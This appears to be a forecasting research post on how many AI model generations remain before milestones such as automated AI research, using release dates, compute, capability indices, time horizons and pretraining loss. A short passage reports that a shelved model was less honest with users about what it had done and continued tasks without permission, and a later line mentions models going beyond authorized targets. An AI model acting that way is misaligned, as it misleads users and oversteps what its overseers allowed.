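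Converting a date into a count of generations does not remove uncertainty about the distance. METR names two main uncertainties behind AI timelines: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. Algorithmic progress mostly affects the speed, so it matters less for the count than for the date. The link between compute and automation affects the distance. METR assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation of AI research takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute (e^1.5 to e^4.2). If a generation is a tenfold increase in effective compute, this step alone takes 0.7 to 1.8 generations, however fast progress is.

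The speed of progress cancels out of the count completely only if generations are fixed steps in capability or effective compute. Public releases also depend on budgets and competition. If progress were slow, a company might still release a model every six months, with a smaller improvement each time. The count to the end of 2036 would then be 20 again, though researchers would learn less from each release.

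There is some evidence that later forecast dates go with longer spacing between generations. The AI Futures Project projects slower growth in compute and in the human workforce further into the future. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, with growth falling gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. If every doubling of compute produced a generation, the spacing would rise from about 9 months to 12 months in 2030 and 37 months by 2058.

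In the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, short timelines were also correlated with fast takeoff. Among the runs in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027, 35% had research-speed doublings that shortened faster than in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all runs. But this is weak evidence, because the modelers had built some of the correlation into the simulations. Kokotajlo doubts the correlation and suggests that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, since vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then. If so, the final generations before a late milestone could come very close together, and the count could be much higher than 10.

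A forecast date can move while the number of remaining model generations stays the same, as a recent revision shows. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They were forecasting the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

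Suppose, for illustration, that capability steps used to come every 6 months. At that pace, four steps fit before the end of 2028 (24.8 months ÷ 6, rounded down) and two before the end of 2027 (12.8 ÷ 6). If progress has doubled in speed, steps now come every 3 months, and four fit before the end of 2027 instead of two.

The date and the spacing also need to rest on the same assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so dividing the time until their date by a spacing that includes Anthropic's six-week delay would mix inconsistent assumptions.

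### What a stated count should declare

One of the few published counts appeared on December 2, 2026, in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Häggström thought this was far too short. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude remain between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, on the generous assumption that nothing advances during the waits.

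Simulations give smaller delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days, because research continues with the best model already in use. Lifland puts the delay from the same wait at about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. These results strengthen Häggström's complaint, but they show that multiplying a count by a waiting period does not give the delay.

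Häggström needed only a rough figure. Anyone who wants to check a count like this, or compare it with another, needs the following information.

| What to declare | Häggström's count of six |
|---|---|
| The kind of generation | "Generations of Claudes", with no further definition |
| The milestone | Anthropic can no longer stop its AI |
| The starting point | The start of rapid self-improvement, with no date given |
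| When a model counts as having arrived | Not stated, though the 14-day waits run from the end of training |
| The time until the next generation | Not stated |
| Whether the final model is included | Apparently yes, so five come before it |
| The forecast used, its date and its conditions | None; six is an assumption |
| The spacing, and how it changes | Not stated |
| Whether the spacing depends on the date | Not stated |
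| The range of likely counts | No range, but a footnote calls six possibly "a gross overestimate" |

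## How much time passes between generations?

Since February 2025, OpenAI has released a new top model about every eight weeks, and Anthropic's recent pace is only slightly slower. Most of the OpenAI dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which records when outside developers could first use each model. The list includes models that OpenAI presented as its best at the time, in general or for coding, but not cheaper versions such as GPT-6.1 Sol. For Anthropic, the list follows the strongest line of models since April 2026.

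| Model | Release date | Days since the company's previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | – |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 24, 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 |
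| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 18, 2026 | 76 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 69 |

The date for GPT-5.3-Codex is when it launched in OpenAI's own products, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Outside developers could not build on it until February 24. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements, lists November 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while endoflife.date (2026) lists November 17. For the Claude models, the Fable 5 date comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, the Fable 5.1 date from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the Fable 5.2 date from Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

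OpenAI's ten gaps have a median of 56 days and a mean of 63. Without GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most debatable entries, the median is 76 days. Anthropic's three gaps have a median of 69 days. Its earlier releases were less regular, with about four months between Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and two more before Opus 4.5. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, six months and three version numbers after Opus 4.5, or two months per version.

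One release per quarter is therefore too low an estimate for either company, and one every two months is a better round figure. The table leaves out Google.

OpenAI's last three gaps between releases (76, 56 and 76 days) were longer on average than the four before them (28, 56, 28 and 50 days). Yet Amodei says AI progress accelerated drastically around the summer of 2026. If he is right, the acceleration, at least at OpenAI, came from larger improvements per release rather than more frequent releases.

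### The time between base models

Companies seldom announce a new base model, so the gaps between base models are much less certain. OpenAI released GPT-4o to developers on May 13, 2024, and GPT-4.5 followed nine and a half months later. The next well-supported base model, code-named Spud, dates from about March 2026, about 13 months after GPT-4.5. By gw's reconstruction, the run behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud.

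These gaps have a median of nine and a half months, but they leave out the doubtful cases. OpenAI produced between three and six new base models in the 30 months after GPT-4o, or one every 5 to 10 months on average. Six months is toward the fast end of that range and close to the latest gap. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's pretraining losses over the past year or so. This is some reason to trust the latest gap more than the older ones, though losses can also fall faster because each new base model improves by more.

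Anthropic's record is even sparser. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so Anthropic must have trained it on text from about that time. It could be a new base model or an old one with extra pretraining.

### Three standard spacings

The counts that follow use these values, each for a single company:

| Kind of generation | Spacing | Generations per year | Basis |
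|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier release | 2 months | 6 | Median gaps of 56 days at OpenAI and 69 at Anthropic |
| New base model | 6 months | 2 | Average of 5 to 10 months at OpenAI since GPT-4o, with a latest gap of five or six |
| Hundredfold rise in effective compute | 18 months | 0.67 | Growth of about 22-fold a year |

The base-model figure is the most likely to be wrong. If the true spacing is 10 months, a count that assumes 6 months will be two-thirds too high. The release figure has firmer evidence, but releases are the smallest and least uniform of these steps. GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1, and few safety teams could finish a serious study of one model in that time.

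### Why not extend the trend in the gaps?

The standard spacings are constant, although the previous section's formula allows each gap to be longer or shorter than the last. Estimating the ratio between successive gaps from a few releases is risky, as the early GPT models show. OpenAI introduced GPT-1 on June 11, 2018. GPT-2 followed after 248 days, GPT-3 after another 469 and GPT-4 after another 1,020, so the wait roughly doubled each time. In early 2025 an online commenter extended this pattern to predict GPT-5 in September 2028. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, only 877 days after GPT-4 and about three years earlier than predicted.

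Three gaps give only two ratios, which is very little to base a trend on. The meaning of the version number had also changed. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new number meant a much larger pretraining run, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2025 that GPT-5 would be a system combining many of the company's technologies, including o3. Another commenter replied at the time that a "proper" GPT-5, a base model at least 100 times as large as GPT-4, couldn't be trained until there were big enough data centers, and would probably arrive in 2026. On that view, the forecast was about a different model from the product OpenAI eventually shipped. Spending on AI had grown enormously too, so the conditions behind the early gaps no longer held.

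The doubling rule also fails if o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is counted as GPT-4's successor. OpenAI released it on September 12, 2024, 548 days after GPT-4. Under the rule, the gap would have been about 2,000 days.

The same method now fails in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5, so the gap between whole version numbers shrank to about 45% of the previous one. If every later gap shrank by the same proportion, GPT-7 would arrive after 175 days, in February 2027, and OpenAI would release infinitely many whole-numbered models by mid-July. The median of recent gaps is cruder, but it can't produce a result like that. A forecast that the spacing will change should rest on something other than the release dates, such as a known limit on computing power or an announced delay.

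### One company's models and everyone's

An outside researcher who always studies the newest model gets a new one more often than the standard two months. OpenAI and Anthropic together made eight of the releases in the table between April 7 and November 18, 2026, with a mean gap of 32 days. Within that period, the mean gap was 69 days between OpenAI's releases and 72 days between Anthropic's. Including Google's releases could only shorten the combined gap.

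Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, then 67 days passed before Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed nine days later. If two companies each released every two months on alternating dates, outsiders would get a new model every month. With the actual dates, a researcher who needs six weeks to test a method would probably have treated each close pair as a single round with two models. Testing two models in a round is still useful, because a fault that appears in only one may come from that company's training and not from greater ability in general.

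When several companies release models, though, they mostly add models at a similar level of ability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If two companies each need four more steps to reach a milestone, outsiders will see eight models, but neither company will have taken smaller steps. A safety team deciding whether its method will survive the next step still faces four steps. The time between one company's models is therefore suited to forecasting what a leading developer will build, and the time between models from all companies is suited to estimating how often outsiders get something new to examine.

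### The delays of 2026

Both companies deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026, but this barely shows in their release dates. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks to tighten and test its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026). *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after the announcement. A training pause can take months to affect release dates, and it may not affect them at all.

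OpenAI's next decision, to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, did remove an entry from the list. The company dropped the model in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI moved its safety work to future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

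A count of public releases leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not release. An October release would have split the 76 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra into two gaps, and the median gap between OpenAI's releases would have been between 50 and 56 days. The model still counts as a generation for OpenAI's own researchers, because they trained a more capable system, found that two kinds of misbehavior had become worse, and could use that finding on its successor. Lessons of this kind make generations worth counting, but outsiders could not check this one without a release.

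Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays its next base model. At the standard spacing of 6 months between generations, it lengthens one interval to 7.5 months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and has also paused model launches. Outsiders may therefore wait longer than usual for the next Claude even if the company keeps developing models internally.

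Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. The release dates fit either account.

The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests the delay is small, whatever the motive. Lifland's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities are postponed by 2 to 3 days, which is 5% to 7% of the 42 days. In the simulation behind that figure, researchers keep finding better methods while pretraining is on hold, and the January run can presumably use them. The delay would be longer if Anthropic has also moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is how another commenter on StanislavKrym's post interprets Amodei's essay.

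Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait has a larger estimated effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every such model. However, Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during the wait on an older model that is only slightly behind.

At the standard spacing of two months between releases, a 14-day wait would take up about a quarter of each interval, and researchers could use the newest model for the rest. With the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, a model would become available for research at about the time its successor appeared, so research would run one release behind. With a 90-day wait, it would sometimes run two behind. Yet Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by only about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar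 work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

Cutting the computing power available for research has a much larger estimated effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

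### More time without more generations

A longer gap between generations gives researchers more time with each model, but it doesn't by itself give them more models. The table starts with an invented milestone four capability steps away, with one step every 6 months, and shows the effect of different changes.

| What changes | Months to the milestone | Months between models | Models by then | Size of each step |
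|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All progress runs at half speed | 48 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Research continues, but training runs start less often | 24 | 8 | 3 | 1.33 |
| The company trains intermediate models | 24 | 3 | 8 | 0.5 |

At half speed the count stays at four, because the speed of progress cancels out when generations are fixed steps in capability. If only the training runs slow down, the milestone's date stays the same, fewer models arrive before it, and each one is a bigger jump from the last. The invented case exaggerates by keeping the date fixed, but a postponement that moves dangerous capabilities by 2 or 3 days comes close. A six-week delay removes on average a quarter of a base-model generation before a fixed date (1.5 months ÷ 6 months per generation), but it gives researchers six more weeks with the models they already have, which may be worthwhile if those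 models still have unexplained faults.

To add generations, a company has to divide the same amount of progress into smaller steps, as in the last row. It then has to pay to train and test models it might otherwise have skipped, and it has half as much time for each one unless progress slows too.

Some proposals would lengthen the time between base models but not between releases. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to train models below a certain pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. According to Larsen and colleagues, one of the difficulties he named is that such a limit does not account for advances outside pretraining. The wait for a better base model could grow to a year or more while companies kept releasing models every two months, each with more reinforcement learning than the last.

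## Can the distance be measured in compute or capability instead of years?

A limit on pretraining loss, like the one Pachocki proposed, marks a point on a scale of model quality, not a date. Forecasters can also place a milestone on such a scale, estimate how far it is beyond today's models, and divide that distance by the gain from one generation. The resulting count doesn't depend on the speed of progress.

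Compute grows by multiplication, so the division uses logarithms:

count = log(required compute ÷ current compute) ÷ log(step)

If a milestone needs 1,000 times the compute used for today's best model, it is three generations away if compute grows tenfold per generation (3 orders of magnitude ÷ 1 per generation) and one and a half away if it grows a hundredfold (3 ÷ 2). With hundredfold growth, the next model would have a tenth of the compute needed, and the one after it would have ten times the compute needed.

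### The hundredfold rule

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that training compute grew about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and roughly another 30- to 100-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people came to expect each whole-number GPT release to use about 100 times the training compute of the one before. The online commenter who expected a "proper" GPT-5 only in 2026 was applying this rule.

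The rule covers only hardware. Aschenbrenner also counted better algorithms, and put the rise in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. That is an average of 180-fold to 1,000-fold per GPT number (10^2.25 to 10^3). The longest of the three standard generations, a hundredfold rise in effective compute, is smaller than that average.

Aschenbrenner's best guess was another five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, which he thought made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". If each generation is a hundredfold step, or two orders of magnitude, that would put AGI 2.5 generations after GPT-4. *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated similar trends, with training compute growing about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. It projected a GPT-6-sized model in 2028, meaning one as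 far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Together, those rates give 12-fold growth a year, or about 250,000-fold from 2023 to 2028 (12^5).

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 in September 2026, well ahead of that date. But OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for GPT-6 Astra, and the model only matched its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, so the name isn't evidence that a GPT-6-sized model exists.

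The growth rates give a rough estimate of how far developers have come since GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023, about 3.73 years before December 6, 2026. At 12-fold a year, effective compute has grown about 10,000-fold since then (12^3.73). At 22-fold a year, the rate behind the standard spacing of 18 months, it has grown about 100,000-fold (22^3.73). By the higher estimate, developers have already covered Aschenbrenner's whole distance. By the lower one, they have about 10-fold growth left, or half of a hundredfold generation. Neither forecast has passed its deadline.

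### Less hardware, better methods

The hardware rule no longer fits the models that developers are releasing. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. A model just under Kaplan's figure therefore used about five times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the hardware rule, which counts each hundredfold increase in compute as one generation, that is about a third of a generation (log 5 ÷ log 100 = 0.35).

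*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply adds that the word "most" allows that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Regulators who use compute as a stand-in for capability have the same problem as forecasters. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations, because one of 10^26 can miss capable models. McCandlish expects progress to speed up, even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

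*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If training compute stayed flat, effective compute would take 31 months to rise a hundredfold (log 100 ÷ log 6 = 2.57 years). If training compute also tripled every year, effective compute would grow 18-fold a year and the same rise would take 19 months. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates.

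| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6-fold | 31 |
| 1.6-fold | 9.6-fold | 24 |
| 2-fold | 12-fold | 22 |
| 3-fold | 18-fold | 19 |
| 3.7-fold | 22-fold | 18 |
| 4-fold | 24-fold | 17 |

The standard spacing of 18 months assumes that training compute grows about 3.7-fold a year. This is close to the fourfold trend that 80,000 Hours used, but the Claude models suggest slower growth. Compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 to 10^26 in mid-2026, which would put hundredfold steps 24 months apart. For the spacing to be 18 months, methods would have to improve about 14-fold a year (22 ÷ 1.6). That is possible, since the estimate that methods improve sixfold a year predates 2026 and Kaplan attributes most of the progress to algorithms. Still, 18 months is nearer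 the short end of the plausible range than the middle.

Money, electricity and chip production will eventually limit the growth of compute, and forecasters disagree about when. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, writing before 2026, expected the trend in training compute to continue until 2026, when individual companies would have their first one-gigawatt data-center campuses. METR's timeline model assumes that compute growth will slow in 2030 from 2.6-fold to 2-fold a year. With sixfold algorithmic progress a year, that slowdown would lengthen the time needed for a hundredfold rise in effective compute only from 20 months to 22.

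If compute stopped growing, even 31 months might be too short. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Some of the measured sixfold gain may therefore depend on training runs getting bigger. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

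### Points on the capabilities index

A capability scale removes the need to separate hardware from methods. In its August 2026 model, the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, the frontier is now at about 166 (161 + 15 × 4/12). A hypothetical milestone at 196 would be 30 points away, or three steps of 10 points. Developers would need two years (30 ÷ 15) to reach it, enough for four base models at the standard spacing of 6 months.

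The rate has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. For Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, dprkay uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, taken from METR's assessment of the company. At that rate, the same 30 points would take about 12 months. The milestone would still be three 10-point steps away, but only two base models would arrive by then instead of four, and each would have to make a jump twice as large.

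Some of the difference between 15 and 29 may come from the tests. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic work, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's index at the high end. If so, Anthropic's index would be the better guide to the Automated Coder and similar milestones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found no acceleration on one of them, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not trained them for those conditions.

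It would also be a mistake to assume the rate will keep doubling. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, so the industry's frontier is not moving four times as fast as before.

### Doublings of the time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it is measured by how long tasks take skilled humans. METR originally estimated that it doubled every 7 months, or rose about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that put the doubling time for 2025 models at about 3.5 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

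A forecaster who picks a target length can calculate the number of doublings left as log2(target ÷ 27 hours). The next table does this from December 6, 2026, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and a new base model every 6 months.

| Target | Doublings left | Months needed | Base models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 1 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 3 |
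| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 | 5 |

The targets differ in length by a factor of 120, but only 7 doublings and four base models separate them. At the old rate of one doubling every 7 months, models would reach tasks that take a working year in 43 months.

There are arguments for both slower and faster doublings. The comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the recent speedup came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. That can happen only once, and the commenter thought it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. But the November 2026 figure is nearly the same as the one for 2025 models, so the effect has not worn off yet. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a common view that doublings should eventually get faster, because a model that can plan and correct its errors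 over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast the Automated Coder milestone, but now says it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to that milestone.

### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's window

Pretraining loss is an unusual measure because a developer has named a level at which it expects new capabilities. OpenAI's Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's test set, though this doesn't mean transformative AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki admits to not knowing what the capabilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them. The expectation comes from extrapolating recent progress. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news,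 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

The latest published loss is 0.732, for OpenAI's internal model from November, so the loss must fall another 0.032 to reach the top of the window and 0.052 to reach the bottom. Cotra and Denain, who left the internal model out of their fit, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The times below run from December 6, 2026. The middle row uses the average rate from GPT-4o (0.904, May 2024) to the internal model.

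| Assumed fall per year | Months to 0.70 | Months to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.068 (average since GPT-4o) | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 17 | 28 |

At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach the window in mid-February 2027 and its lower edge in early April. Public models would get there later, since GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.029 behind the internal model, or about two months at that rate.

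The middle row may be the better forecast. If gw is right that two years of delayed pretraining gains arrived together, the recent rate includes a backlog that OpenAI has now used up. The lack of a matching break in the capability indices fits this account. Techkoll reports another METR finding that also fits, which is that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The speedup itself ranges from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend. But Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

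The recent rate can't last long. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.732 to zero in 4.7 years, which would require the model to predict every token of unseen code with certainty.

One can also count steps without using a rate. If each new model improves on the last by 0.029, as the internal model did on GPT-6.2 Astra, the window is between 1.1 and 1.8 steps away. The next model would be at 0.703, just short of the window, and the one after that at 0.674, past it. OpenAI could cross the whole window without having a model inside it to study. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra was about 0.115, and another step of that size would take the next model down to about 0.617.

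These figures apply only to OpenAI. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split each word into many more tokens, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to the window than they are.

Loss also misses what reinforcement learning adds, so models with equal loss can differ greatly in capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures this effect in open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same share held for closed models, the ECI would still rise by about 8 points a year (15 × 0.52) with no improvement in loss, though Ivanov is unsure that it does. The two measures recently moved together at Anthropic, where an unreleased Claude model from November had a much lower loss and a markedly higher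 capability score than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心.

The next table converts the standard generations into all four units at the rates above.

| Scale and current rate | Release (2 months) | Base model (6 months) | Long step (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, 22-fold a year | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 100-fold |
| ECI, 15 points a year | 2.5 points | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.5-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
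| OpenAI's loss, falling 0.156 a year | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.234 |

### Nobody knows where the milestone lies

The division needs a target, and no one knows how much compute, how many ECI points or how low a loss AGI requires. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, made the best-known attempt to estimate the compute in 2020, using biology as a guide. She put the computation of a human brain over childhood and youth at about 10^24 operations, and that of all animal brains over the course of evolution at about 10^41. These figures differ by a factor of 10^17, which is 8.5 generations if each uses 100 times as much compute as the last. Developers have already passed the lower figure without reaching AGI, but that rules out very little.

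More recent estimates are narrower because they start from what models can already do. If a generation is a hundredfold increase in effective compute, each factor of ten in the estimate adds half a generation, or 9 months at the standard spacing. A forecaster who is unsure whether the milestone needs 10 or 10,000 times today's effective compute is therefore unsure whether it is half a generation (9 months) or two generations (36 months) away.

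One solution is to use a scale on which the milestone has a natural position. The AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. An AI that could replace those engineers should provide a very high uplift, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for it in August was 20-fold. He estimated the current uplift at 2-fold and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log2 19), or 21 months from August. About 17 of those months remain, enough for about 2.8 new base models at one every 6 months. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier.

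This method replaces uncertainty about the target with uncertainty about the starting point. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an April survey. Kokotajlo's other assumptions give 6.6 doublings from a starting point of 1.2 and 2.7 from 4. Subtracting the four months since August leaves time for four new base models in the first case and only one in the second. Survey answers may well be too high, and METR thought its own figures were too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in its study.

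### Do the steps have equal size?

Even with a known target, the steps toward it might not be comparable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal intervals. One degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but going from 10% to 20% on a benchmark may take a small improvement in ability or an enormous one.

Lewis argues that the more sophisticated scales have the same fault. The ECI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve based on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. This spacing depends on the curve Epoch chose, and other curves fit the data as well. Lewis considers that choice a fairly minor issue because it doesn't change the broad picture. The larger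 problem is that the method assumes the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, steady growth in the index might reflect changes in the benchmarks, which researchers keep redesigning to tell the latest models apart.

If a model's time horizon in hours measured its capability directly, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but isn't proportional to it.

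The best reply is that counting model generations doesn't require a scale with equal intervals. Lewis accepts that these scales mostly put models in the right order. If a milestone lies at a certain ECI score and each new base model gains about the same number of points, dividing the remaining points by that gain gives the number of models left, whether or not every point represents the same amount of ability. Lewis describes the straight line of ECI scores and the steep curve of time horizons as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If so, the two should give similar counts.

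The forecaster needs the pattern to continue. The time-horizon trend has stayed close to one doubling every 3.5 months since 2025, but OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend, so counts based on loss deserve less trust.

Lewis's argument is weaker against effective compute than against the capability scales. Counts of operations have a true zero and equal units. A researcher can measure algorithmic progress by judging that an old model and a new one are equally capable, then comparing the compute each one took. This requires only a scale that ranks models correctly, although Davidson's point about large training runs still applies.

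The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know how big the next step will be. For example, an alignment researcher may ask whether a method that worked on GPT-6.2 Astra will face a larger jump this time than last time. A gain of 7.5 ECI points doesn't show this if the points are unequal. It is more useful to measure the relevant behavior on successive models, as OpenAI did when it counted how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra went beyond their authorized targets.

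## What counts do forecasting models and surveys imply?

Forecasting models estimate how much capability must still improve and how fast it is improving, but the published result is usually a date. To convert that date into a count, the calculations below divide the number of months between December 6, 2026 and the forecast date by the standard spacings. This gives the average count for someone who doesn't know when the next model is due. A month without a day means the middle of that month, and a year alone means July 1.

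### Models of automated coding and research

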